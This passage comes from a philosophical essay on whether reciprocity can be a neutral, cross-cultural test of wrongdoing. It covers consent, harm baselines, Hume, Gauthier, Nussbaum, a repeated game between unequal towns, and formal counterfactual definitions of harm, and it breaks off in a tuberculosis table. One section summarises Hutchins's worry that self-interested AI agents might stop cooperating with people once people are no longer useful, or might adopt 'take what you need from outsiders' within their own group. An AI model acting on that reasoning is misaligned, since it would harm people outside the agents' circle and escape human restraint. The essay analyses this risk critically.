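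The dispatcher could instead report both comparisons and take no side. "Farm A has 15 units less than before and 5 more than an equal share" is true whatever one thinks about fairness. But the dispatcher also has to set the gates, and leaving them at 70 and 30 is also a choice. It deprives Farm B of 20 units every day if the baseline is equal shares.

### Pressure and ignorance

People can say for themselves whether they consent, which might make consent a more neutral input, but their agreement can be worthless if someone obtains it at knifepoint. Štěpán's criterion of voluntariness therefore excludes consent that someone gets by threatening an imposition. This creates another circularity, because whether an exchange is an imposition depends on whether the parties consented, which in turn depends on whether one of them threatened an imposition.

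The stream example again shows that the test needs a prior account of who is entitled to what. Farm A's owner tells Farm B's owner, "Pay me or I'll close the gate." If she owns the water, she is offering to sell some of it, but if he is entitled to half the stream, she is extorting him by threatening to take his share. Nobody can tell from her words which it is, and he may feel equally desperate either way.

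Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, pressed this point against defenders of the free market. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he considered a worker who takes a job on bad terms because he has to eat. Nobody threatens to hurt him, but all the food he can reach belongs to someone else, and the law will stop him if he takes any without paying. Property law therefore helps determine what wage he will accept. Hale thought workers exert pressure too, because they can withhold labour that employers need. He called all this pressure coercion without implying that it was wrong, and thought one has to ask in each case whether the law distributes the power to coerce in a good way.

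If every kind of pressure Hale described made consent invalid, no wage contract would pass the test. But if only illegal threats did, a thirsty traveller would count as consenting freely when the owner of the only well charged him everything he had. Most people would draw the line somewhere in between, and might ask whether the well owner had caused the traveller's thirst, whether the traveller had any tolerable alternative, or whether the price was far above what other travellers pay. These considerations all seem reasonable, but they can support different verdicts, and people who agree on the facts of the sale may still disagree about which considerations should count.

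Ignorance raises the same difficulty. Štěpán's duty to disclose covers whatever the parties "need to know about", but does not specify how much that is. In 1815 a New Orleans merchant named Organ learned, before the news was widely known, that Britain and the United States had made peace. He bought a large quantity of tobacco from sellers who had not heard, and the price soon rose sharply. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to share the news, though it added that neither party may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other". The judges therefore used the idea of imposition but did not count silence alone as an imposition.

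Štěpán would presumably disagree, since his criterion covers buyers as well as sellers. But he also lists knowledge as an interest and calls it a form of capital. A merchant who has spent years building a network of informants has demonstrated an interest in hearing things first, and a duty to disclose would protect the sellers at his expense. Choosing between his interest and theirs depends on whether people should be able to profit from what they know, and commercial cultures have long disagreed about that.

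Some cases are still clear. A seller who passes off poison as medicine has not obtained consent on any view a reasonable person is likely to defend. Disagreement begins with bargains that both sides accept even though one is poor or badly informed and the other knows it.

### Stolen phones and killings

A test might not need weights if it only had to determine whether an act was wrong, but people often need to know how wrong it is, for example when they decide on a punishment or when every available option imposes on somebody. The commenter who compared genocide with a stolen phone also asked Jump about acts that impose on one person while helping another, as a great many acts do.

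People can rank some losses without relying on the values of a particular culture. Nearly anyone, for example, would hand over a phone to save their own life. A defender of a universal test can compare other pairs the same way, such as a bruise and a lost leg. This gives at least a partial ranking, which is enough for many decisions.

Comparing losses to different people is harder, especially when many people are involved. Suppose a phone theft has a weight of 1 and a killing a weight of 1,000,000. If weights add up, then 1,000,001 thefts are worse than a killing, which many people find absurd. They could say that no number of thefts outweighs a life. But cities permit ordinary traffic, which spares many people a little inconvenience and predictably kills a few. Anyone who gives life absolute priority has to explain why this is acceptable. Both views have thoughtful defenders, and the idea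 of reciprocity favours neither.

Comparisons between different kinds of interest are harder still. The tanner loses his livelihood if the tannery closes, and the pilgrims lose a place they consider holier than any livelihood if it stays open. Each might give up what the other wants to keep, so asking them what they would sacrifice yields opposite rankings. Feinberg proposed principles for ranking interests but accepted that they do not replace judgement. In a passage quoted by Harcourt, he wrote that the legislator must finally compare conflicting interests "using his own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". Whoever programs the formula into a machine makes this judgement in advance.

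### Putting oneself in the other's place

The parties could perhaps settle these inputs themselves by reversing roles, as the Golden Rule asks, but George Bernard Shaw objected that other people may have different tastes. For example, a sociable man who would love a surprise party gives one for a shy colleague, who hates it. He has followed the rule as he understood it but projected his own preferences onto her.

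Hare's answer was that the host should imagine being in his colleague's position with *her* likes and dislikes. Hare developed this idea in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and extended it in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In the later version, someone who fully grasps another person's suffering comes to prefer, as strongly as that person does, that it not happen to him if he were in that person's place. He then has to weigh everyone's preferences as though they were his own. The colleague's dread of the party would outweigh the host's pleasure in giving it, so he would take her out for a quiet lunch instead.

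This solves the problem of taste, but it also counts every other preference. Anyone applying the method must also imagine being the resident who hates his neighbours' drinking, with all his disgust. If enough residents felt as he does, and the drinkers were not very attached to their wine, Hare's method would favour a ban. The Victorian Web mentions a far worse case, a fanatical Nazi who wants all Jews dead. If harm is the frustration of desire, preventing the killing harms him too.

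Hare thought, surely rightly, that the victims' preferences would be far stronger than the Nazi's in any realistic case. Most people would add that the Nazi's desire should not count at all, however many Nazis shared it. But excluding such desires requires a judgment about which interests matter. Changing places helps people notice interests they would otherwise miss, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

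### Three replies

Defenders of the test have several general answers, one of which is that they observe interests and do not choose them. Štěpán stresses that his account of property is descriptive, and an anthropologist could indeed list the things villagers guard and maintain without approving of any of them. The list would help a visiting engineer who had never heard of the sacred spring.

But the list would include both the pilgrims' interest and the tanner's, and further observation would not show which the law should protect. Watching what people defend also favours those with the means to defend things, a problem that bears on who counts as a party. And the test may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the law protected whatever people visibly defended, the resident who hates alcohol would have a reason to picket his neighbours' houses. In Harcourt's examples, people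 who had once objected to immorality began to speak of harm when harm was what counted.

Another answer is that a concept can still have meaning when people dispute how to apply it. Judges argue constantly about what counts as negligence, but a surgeon who leaves a clamp inside a patient is negligent. This is a good reply to critics who want to abandon the vocabulary of harm. Smith believes that public debate would improve if the harm principle were "retired from duty". Tahzib argues that harm should be defined by a systematic theory of morality or justice, and concludes that it would be better to argue about such theories directly. On his view, calling an act harmful reports what the theory has already established, so the word adds little to the explanation.

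That may be the right advice for philosophers. But villagers can agree that the tanner should have told them what he was pouring into the spring even if they never agree on a theory of justice, and talking about harm may help them find a remedy. Harcourt thinks the collapse he describes could be beneficial. It could make people notice that a ban also harms those it restricts, and look for narrower solutions. For instance, the tanner might treat his waste or stop work during the pilgrimage season.

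The comparison with negligence is less helpful for the stream. Disputes about negligence often arise because the word is vague and the case is borderline, whereas both farmers know their shares of the stream to the unit. They disagree about what each was entitled to, and a clearer definition of "imposition" would not settle that. Jump considers it an advantage of his framework that many moral disagreements reduce to disputes about coercion and permission. But the farmers would still disagree if they put their dispute in those terms. One would say that the dispatcher had taken her water without permission, and the other that his neighbour had been taking his without permission for years.

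The last reply is that every ethical framework has premises, and that those of reciprocity are unusually widely shared. The first claim is true. Utilitarians assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and contractualists assume something about which reasons count, so it would be unfair to reject reciprocity for having premises. The objection succeeds only against the claim that the test is neutral. Someone who dropped that claim could accept everything said here about baselines and weights and still think reciprocity is the best test available.

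How widely people share the premises depends on how precisely one states them. Respect for property was common in the survey by Curry and colleagues, but societies differed over who could own what. The farmers at Farm A and Farm B both believe in respecting property, but they could both sign a declaration against taking other people's water and still disagree about where to set the gates. Premises about serious bodily injury are probably more useful, because a stabbing victim doesn't need a theory of baselines to show that he has lost something that was his.

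Defenders would therefore do better to state their inputs and argue for them, as Scanlon and Wong do with theirs. They could say that the baseline should be equal shares of the water because neither farm made the stream, and that farms should have three years to adjust because trees take time to replace. Farm A's owner might reject both reasons, but she would know what they were. If the number 50 appeared only in the dispatcher's code, she would hear that a neutral test had found no imposition and might never discover that somebody had chosen the baseline.

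## Who is owed reciprocity when power is unequal

Both farmers can complain about the dispatcher because its test counts them as parties. Suppose the stream crosses a border, and waste from tanners in the farmers' town reaches a village in another country. The villagers lose their drinking water without having agreed to it. But the law that Štěpán recommends demands reciprocity only "between the citizens" and forbids harm to third parties only if the same legal system covers them, so the tanners have broken no rule.

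A test like this is universal in form but narrow in reach. Written out, it is

for every society *s* and every act *a*, *a* is wrong in *s* if *a* imposes on a member of *s*.

Every society can use this test, and it means the same thing everywhere, but it protects only the members of the society using it. A stateless refugee belongs to no society, so nothing people do to her counts as wrong under the test.

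Štěpán's restriction to citizens fits his starting point that people refrain from robbery when they gain more by restraint. He also asks, "Why should we let you have control over anything on our territory?", and answers similarly that the group will do better by letting the person have it. A newcomer with useful skills or a willingness to fight can give that answer, but a sick refugee may have nothing to offer. The villagers downstream would have a stronger claim if they bought the town's leather or kept an army, but their claim would weaken again if they stopped.

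### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 enquiry into morals, openly accepted this consequence. He argued that people have rules of property only because such rules are useful. Nobody owns the air, because there is enough for everyone, and nobody blames the survivors of a shipwreck for grabbing whatever might save them. He then imagined rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be obliged, out of humanity, to give them "gentle usage", but would owe them no justice. They would have no property, and could keep things only as long as we let them. Hume thought this was plainly our situation with animals.

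The creatures Hume imagines can reason, and they evidently resent what people do to them. They lack only the power to make people feel the effects of that resentment. *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes their position in social-sounding terms, such as command, obedience and tenure, yet denies that we form a society with them, because a society requires some degree of equality.

Hume writes that Europeans' great superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to "imagine" that they stood towards those peoples as humans stand towards animals, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He seems to disapprove, but on his theory, if the Europeans had really been as superior as they imagined, their conduct would have violated only humanity, not justice. He also says that men in many nations reduce women to something like slavery, and that men everywhere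 are strong enough to keep this up if they act together. He thinks women commonly escape because their charm breaks up the men's alliance, but this gives little protection to a woman whom no man wishes to please.

Hume regards gentle treatment as a duty, so he does not excuse cruelty. A cow with a kind owner may have a better life than a labourer with rights and a harsh employer. But under his theory, neither the cow nor anyone acting for her can demand kind treatment as her due when the owner loses patience. A reciprocity test meant to cover all wrongdoing is harsher than Hume's theory, because it has no separate duty of humanity.

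Hume expected justice to spread as families joined into societies, societies began to trade, and people learned that extending their rules was useful. His account fits a good deal of history and explains why merchants have a reason to deal fairly with foreigners, but it gives nobody a reason to include those who will never be useful.

### A repeated game between unequal towns

Štěpán objects that libertarianism rewards groups for breaking the rule against aggression and sets up a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. His own account may have the same problem when one group is much stronger than another.

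Suppose two towns trade every season, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gets a payoff of *R* = 3. A town that cheats an honest partner gets *T* = 5, and the partner gets 0. If both cheat, each gets *P* = 1. Each town threatens to stop cooperating permanently after any cheating. Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measure how much a town values next season's payoff compared with this season's.

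A town that stays honest gets *R* every season, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A town that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later season, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Cooperation can therefore last between towns that care about the next season at least half as much as about this one.

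Suppose one town becomes stronger, perhaps because it has found other suppliers or can take what it wants by force. Its own *P* then rises. If δ is the chance of another season, the relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) seasons on average, which gives an idea of how demanding each threshold is.

| Stronger town's payoff after cooperation ends | Lowest δ at which it stays honest | Average number of seasons needed |
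|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 | No finite number |

At 2.8, the stronger town loses very little when trade ends, so the loss outweighs the 2 units it gains by cheating only if it expects a long future with its partner. At 3 it loses nothing, so the threat does not deter it, however patient it is. Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat the weaker town can make in this game, so no other threat would work either. Hume's creatures are worse off than the weaker town, because their masters can take everything without a fight.

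The formula contains only the stronger town's payoffs, so the stronger town's threshold is the same whether ending trade would starve the weaker town or only inconvenience it.

The weaker town can try to buy cooperation. Suppose it gives the stronger town 0.6 each season, so that the stronger town gets 3.6 from honest trade and the weaker one gets 2.4. If the stronger town's *P* is 2.8, this transfer lowers its threshold from 0.91 to 0.64 and raises the weaker town's from 0.5 to 0.65. Trade can then continue if both have a discount factor of at least 0.65. Both towns prefer this to ending trade, but the weaker one is paying tribute, much as the poor and weak in Harman's account accept a moral code that favours the rich.

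Evolution might have given people a concern for fairness that does not depend on such calculations. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) studies games in which players act on a mixture of their own payoff and a moral motive. It represents fairness as a bonus for outcomes in which the two players do about equally well. A motive is stable if those who have it do at least as well on average as everyone else, even when a few people adopt some other motive. Fairness was stable in every type of game studied, while care for others was stable only in some. This is encouraging, but the main results concern symmetric games with two choices, in which the players' positions are interchangeable, and a group that is always the weaker side is not in that situation.

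### Gauthier and people who cannot contribute

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern attempt to derive morality from mutual advantage. Gauthier starts with people who pursue their own aims and asks which limits on their conduct they would have reason to accept. This approach appeals to anyone looking for a standard that holds across cultures, because it offers a reason to people who share none of one's moral beliefs. He argues that people benefit from becoming reliable, because those whom others can recognize as reliable get offers of cooperation that cheats do not. He also argues that bargaining must not start from what the stronger side has already seized. A master who offers to free his slaves in return for their continued service is not proposing a fair exchange, because he gained his bargaining position by coercing them.

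Gauthier therefore does not simply side with the powerful, but his argument gives people a reason to restrain themselves only towards those with whom they can expect to cooperate profitably. He acknowledges this in a passage quoted in *Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum, 2003). He says that old people have paid for their care by their earlier work. The harder problem for him is disabled people whose care costs more than they could produce, "an issue which, understandably, no one wants to face".

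A contractarian can include some of them. A healthy bricklayer knows he might fall off a roof, so he has a selfish reason to support an insurance scheme that would look after him. This reason doesn't extend to people born with severe disabilities, because everyone in the bargain already knows they were not born with one. Parents who love a disabled child may make her protection a requirement for their own cooperation, but this protects her only as long as she has parents with something to offer, so it doesn't cover an orphan with the same condition.

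Nussbaum describes two people with disabilities. Sesha, who is in her late twenties, loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and someone has to wash, dress and feed her. Jamie, who has Down syndrome, is three and can imitate a waiter bringing his favourite foods. He will probably hold a job one day, though he will need his family more than most people do. Nussbaum objects that social contract theorists design society's institutions for people who can cooperate fully, and consider people like Sesha only afterwards.

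Nussbaum makes this complaint even against John Rawls, whose theory relies much less on self-interest than Gauthier's. Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. But he kept the idea of a contract between people of roughly equal powers who cooperate over a complete life. He admitted that his theory might fail on what we owe to disabled people and animals. Nussbaum proposes starting instead from people's dignity and what they are able to do and be. On this view, dignity does not depend on being rational or productive.

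Her objection also applies to more people than it first seems to. Nearly everyone depends heavily on others in infancy, and most do again in illness or old age. She cites an American estimate from 1998 that 22.4 million households, almost one in four, were caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Gauthier could answer that most of the people receiving this care had contributed earlier, while they were working. But then their claim to care would depend on their past work, so someone who had been ill since youth would have a weaker claim to the same care.

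Who can contribute also depends partly on how other people have arranged things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) describes a "human variation" model, which attributes many of disabled people's difficulties to a mismatch between them and their surroundings. If an office has only stairs, an accountant in a wheelchair cannot contribute there, and denying her a ramp because she does not contribute would be circular. But ramps and better software would not enable Sesha to contribute, so this reply applies to only some of the people the bargain excludes.

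According to Lister's *Justice and Reciprocity* (2010), the philosopher Allen Buchanan called the view that excludes severely disabled people "justice as self-interested reciprocity", and agreed that it leaves them with charity instead of justice. The alternative, named in the title of Buchanan's 1990 article *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*, is a subject-centred theory, which bases people's claims on facts about them, such as their needs, regardless of what they can contribute or threaten.

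Lister tries to keep reciprocity and drop the exclusion. He thinks fair sharing matters because it establishes a relationship in which people recognize each other as equals. A healthy man who refuses to help repair the flood wall treats his neighbours as less than equals, but a bedridden man who cannot help does not. So only unwillingness to contribute weakens someone's claim to a fair share. This clearly improves on counting contributions, but it seems to protect Jamie more securely than Sesha, because it is hard to see how Sesha could recognize anyone as an equal or fail to do so.

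Lister also argues that some duties do not depend on reciprocity. We must not torture a captured torturer for some small benefit, even though he would have tortured us, and we must save a drowning man if we easily can, even if he would not have saved us. These cases involve a life or terrible suffering, which matters apart from any relationship. If that is right, the prohibitions that make the reciprocity test look most convincing, such as those on killing and maiming, do not come from reciprocity. Reciprocity would still help determine how people should share what they produce together, which is a much smaller task than judging every wrong.

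Other philosophers have revised the idea of a contract or added to it. Silvers and Francis (2005), in *Justice through Trust*, propose a contract that people reach through a culture of trust rather than by bargaining, so it could include someone who cannot negotiate. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* recommends supplementing the contract with ideals of care and of fiduciary duty, the duty of someone such as a trustee to act for another person's good. The father who pulls his daughter back from the road is acting as a fiduciary, and he would owe her the same protection even if she could never do anything for him in return.

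### AI agents as parties

In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, DeLesley Hutchins argues that AI agents could work out a cooperative morality for themselves. He assumes that the agents have different goals and act selfishly, but gain more over time by cooperating than by cheating. Each agent first judges particular acts by whether they are good or bad for itself. It then forms general rules, and finally judges each rule by whether it would help or hinder the other agents if everyone followed it. The resulting moral code restricts what agents may do but does not set their goals. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could keep making them, provided it let the others pursue their own goals.

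Hutchins proposes testing such codes in computer simulations, because thought experiments are often wrong. He considers the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma too simple for this. Its players meet only in pairs and cannot talk or form groups, so several weak players cannot unite to punish a strong one. These omissions matter for the two towns too, since a league of small towns could cut off a large one that cheated any of them.

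An example from Hutchins shows how narrow a negotiated morality could be. One agent wants paperclips, another wants profit and a third wants biodiversity. Hutchins imagines that after they agree on a code, the agent that wants profit sells steel to the agent that wants paperclips, while the third "looks on helplessly". The animals and plants are not agents in the group, and the only agent that cares about them cannot stop the sale.

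Hutchins acknowledges that the approach could fail. He notes that a few ordinary people can overpower the strongest individual, which gives individuals good reason to cooperate, but that nations, companies and AI systems can differ in power far more. He expects AI agents to go on cooperating with people while people provide something of value, such as maintaining data centres. He thinks the danger would increase sharply if the agents no longer needed such help. In the game, their *P* would then have risen close to *R* or above it.

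He also worries that AI agents might form a group of their own. They could then ask whether a rule would be good for every member of that group and adopt "take what you need from outsiders" without inconsistency. Hutchins wants the group to be as large as is practical, but admits he cannot show from first principles why it should be. This is a large concession, because the argument was supposed to start from the benefits of cooperation alone, and those benefits do not determine who belongs to the group.

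Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, deny that machines could share reciprocal duties with people. They follow the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that a duty must have authority over everyone involved, whichever position they are in. A person can appeal to French law against someone else only if it binds them both. Similarly, a woman who asks a bank clerk to judge her loan application on its merits must accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed.

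Brand and Nannini conclude that the two sides must be the same kind of being, or they could not exchange roles. They hold that a machine can never take part, because it has no fear of death or feelings of insecurity and does not justify its actions by moral norms as people do. The bank's staff still owe the applicant reasons, and tools that explain an AI system's recommendations are valuable because they help the staff understand and judge those reasons.

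The idea of shared authority explains why the clerk's duty doesn't depend on power. He owes the applicant a fair hearing even if she is poor and no other bank will see her. The requirement of similarity is harder to defend. A clerk and a customer can exchange roles because both understand lending, and it is not obvious why this should depend on fear of death. Brand and Nannini accept Korsgaard's point that reciprocal authority does not work for children and other animals. They set these cases aside because AI systems take over the work of fully rational adults. That is a good reason to hold the bank's staff responsible for its decisions, but it doesn't show that a being outside the shared authority has no claims, since children plainly have some. If machines cannot share this authority, reciprocity will not restrain them, so the people who build and run them will have to.

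### Changing places with the weaker side

Role reversal seems to offer a way to repair the reciprocity account, because it ignores who is stronger. The stronger town would have to imagine being the weaker one. It can risk cheating because it still gets 2.8 when trade ends, but in the weaker town's place it would get 1. "We can manage without you" would therefore no longer justify cheating, although it is still true. The tanners would likewise have to imagine drinking from the stream below the border, even though the villagers have no army.

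But the two sides' interests still need weighing, as they did under Hare's method. Suppose the stronger town could conquer the weaker one, and would then get 5.5 a season while the weaker one got 1. The average would be 3.25, more than the 3 each gets from honest trade. Someone who imagined an equal chance of living in either town, and cared only about the average, would choose conquest, but someone who asked, as Scanlon does, which side had the stronger objection would reject it.

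People also have to decide whose place to imagine themselves in. If the method includes only those who could make the same exchange themselves, it leaves out Sesha and every animal. If it includes any being whose life can go well or badly for it, it covers Sesha and animals, and a farmer has to consider what his cattle endure. The second version is more plausible, but the idea of an exchange doesn't imply it. It requires a prior belief that suffering matters even when the sufferer can't make a claim or honour one.

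Role reversal thus adds a value to the reciprocity account, namely that a party's interests count equally however well it can defend them. Consistency alone can't supply this value. A robber asked to imagine being the victim can consistently reply that he isn't, and that he would expect the victim to rob him if their positions were reversed. Most people will think he is wrong, with good reason, but they can't prove it to him by Gauthier's method, which appeals only to what he wants.

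The value doesn't replace incentives either, because the stronger town may admit that cheating is unfair and cheat anyway. An outside authority could deter it with a fine of 1.8 for every season after it breaks off cooperation. This would bring its payoff in those seasons from 2.8 back down to 1, and the threshold back to 0.5. Laws against cruelty to animals work in a similar way, since a court can punish people the dog can't retaliate against. However, the court's officials need some reason to take the trouble, and the dog can never repay them.

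## Turning a test of harm into something a machine can apply

An automated system may lack the rough idea of cruelty that a court official relies on when enforcing a law against cruelty to dogs, so its designers need a definition that a program can calculate with. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of harm, mostly with medicine and self-driving cars in mind. Harm differs from imposition, as the competitive examination and the secret nap showed. But a definition of harm is a natural place to start, because a machine applying the reciprocity test would have to work out who had lost what.

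### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the view that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so the survival rate is the same.

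A system that looked only at survival would be indifferent between the two. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it. To capture this preference, they define the harm of an action *a*, compared with a default action *d*, as the expected value of

max(0, *U*(*d*) − *U*(*a*))

where *U*(*a*) is how well off the person is after *a*, and *U*(*d*) is how well off she would have been after *d*. Taking the maximum with zero stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the harm is the share of patients who die under *a* but would have lived under *d*.

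Calculating this share requires knowing how the same patient would have fared under each option. Richens and colleagues suppose that patients have three independent traits. Half are robust and would recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only those who are resistant and not robust, while treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 therefore harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are both robust and allergic.

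The same traits give other figures if the default changes.

| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

If treatment 1 is the default, treatment 2 harms the patients who would have survived treatment 1 but are allergic to treatment 2. They are 20 per cent of the 80 per cent who would have survived, or 16 per cent of all patients. If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 is the harmful one, although nothing about the drugs or the patients has changed.

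The figures also depend on traits that a trial alone cannot reveal, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. For either treatment, a trial would show only that half of the untreated patients and 80 per cent of the treated ones survive. Those results are compatible with a drug that harms nobody and with one that harms 20 per cent. To tell the treatments apart, doctors would need to know how the drugs work, for example that treatment 2 causes a fatal allergy. But that is at least a question of fact that research can help answer.

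No research could discover the right default. Richens and colleagues leave it to whoever uses the definition, just as researchers choose what to compare a drug with, and they consider this freedom an advantage. In one of their examples, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but he gives nothing and the patient dies. They use treatment 1 as his default, so there is a 60 per cent chance that his inaction caused her death. In another, a passer-by with no duty of care gives nothing and the patient dies. They use no treatment as his default, so his harm is zero. These verdicts are sensible, but the medical facts are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the doctor's duty, which somebody has to know about before calculating the harm.

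### Trading harm against benefit

Once somebody has chosen a default, the definition is useful. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average outcome. Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 benefits 40 per cent of patients and harms 10 per cent, treatment 1 benefits 30 per cent and harms none, and both raise survival by 30 points. A designer who wants a system to avoid harm can have it maximize

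*V* = *U* − λ*h*

where *h* is the harm and λ is the system's *harm aversion*. With no treatment as the default and λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Any λ above zero favours treatment 1 here, but its size matters when the less harmful option also works less well. If treatment 1 saved only 75 per cent of patients and still harmed nobody, the system would prefer it only if λ were above 0.5. Nothing in the mathematics determines how many lives it is acceptable to lose to avoid killing someone.

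Harm aversion also differs from ordinary caution. Suppose Alice has money in the stock market, and her AI assistant can increase the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds ten dollars to whatever she would have got. An assistant averse to variable returns never chooses the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant averse to harming Alice has no reason to cancel, because it is not responsible for the market's ups and downs.

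Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They found that a somewhat lower dose than the most effective one could reduce the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the effect, which most doctors would want to know whatever they thought about λ.

They also prove a more general result. Suppose a system's goal depends only on what the system does and what happens afterwards, without any comparison to what would otherwise have happened. Under mild conditions, some change in circumstances will make the system choose needlessly harmful actions, even if engineers retrain it after the change. This is a good argument for building such comparisons into a system. But "needlessly harmful" means harmful compared with the chosen default, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one default to another.

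### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have caused something better. They also use a more refined notion of cause. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the simple comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so it harmed him.

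The same method handles Edwards's case of two malicious doctors. If we hold fixed that Doctor B never poisoned the patient, her fever would have ended without Doctor A's drug. Doctor A therefore harmed her, provided that the default is recovery.

That proviso can vary with culture, as Beckers and colleagues show with the example of a tip. A customer thinks about tipping a waiter and decides to keep the money. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, they assume that the waiter gets a tip by default, so the customer harms him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, so the customer does no harm. This is very close to what a defender of one test for all cultures wants, since the definition stays the same while the default follows local custom.

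But a default that follows custom cannot be used to condemn that custom, just as a test could not be used to condemn forced marriage if each society set all the test's inputs. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing defaults and do not claim that defaults must always follow custom. They accept that people can disagree about whether, for instance, a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life, and they treat this as a disagreement about the default.

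The list of available actions is another input. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its designers have assumed that the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Let no injury count as 1, hitting the fence as 0.5 and the collision as 0. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can reply that the alternative was worse. Bob says he would have avoided both if the car had warned him. If the list includes a warning and Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer can no longer defend itself that way. Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to locate such a disagreement precisely, not to resolve it. That would help a court, but the court would still have to decide whether the manufacturer was entitled to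 leave the warning out.

### Rival verdicts on the same facts

The two groups also disagree about the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives at once, so treatment 1 harms those who die after taking it but would have survived treatment 2. The 20 per cent seems to be everyone whom treatment 2 kills, including the 4 per cent who would have died whatever the doctors did.

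Richens and colleagues object that people don't usually talk about medicines this way. If a drug fails a patient whom another drug would have saved, we say it was less effective, not that it harmed her. This objection seems right for a drug on a pharmacy shelf, but it is less convincing when applied to a doctor who had both drugs and a test for the allergy. They concede that comparison with the best option may suit a doctor who knows which treatment each patient needs.

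They offer stronger counterexamples to Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Most people would say the officer could not have saved him. In another case, a thief takes money from Bob's account and a kind colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up exactly where he expected to be, so if that expectation is the default, as seems obvious, the theft harmed nobody. A reciprocity test would still condemn the thief because Bob never agreed to the transfer, which is an advantage of considering consent as well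 as outcomes.

Richens and colleagues' definition of harm also requires a choice about whether to count an act's effect on what other people do. They illustrate this with two stories. In the first, Alice steals one dollar from Bob just before a more skilful thief, Eve, would have stolen two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both stories. In each, Alice's act leaves Bob with the middle outcome and prevents the worst one. Yet it seems natural to say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues reach these verdicts by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve in the robbery and including it in the shooting.

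Consent does not distinguish the two stories either, since Bob would presumably prefer Alice's act to Eve's in both. The relevant difference seems to be Alice's motive, because she shot Bob to spare him but robbed him for the dollar. The equations do not include her motive, so a machine given only the equations could not determine which version of harm to calculate.

### Changing the comparison as treatments improve

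Doctors usually compare a new treatment with the current one, and the default changes whenever they adopt something better. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that this can lead in a circle. They rank six possible outcomes of tuberculosis from 1, death within a year, to 6, a full cure without side effects, and imagine these results:

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average rank |
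|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

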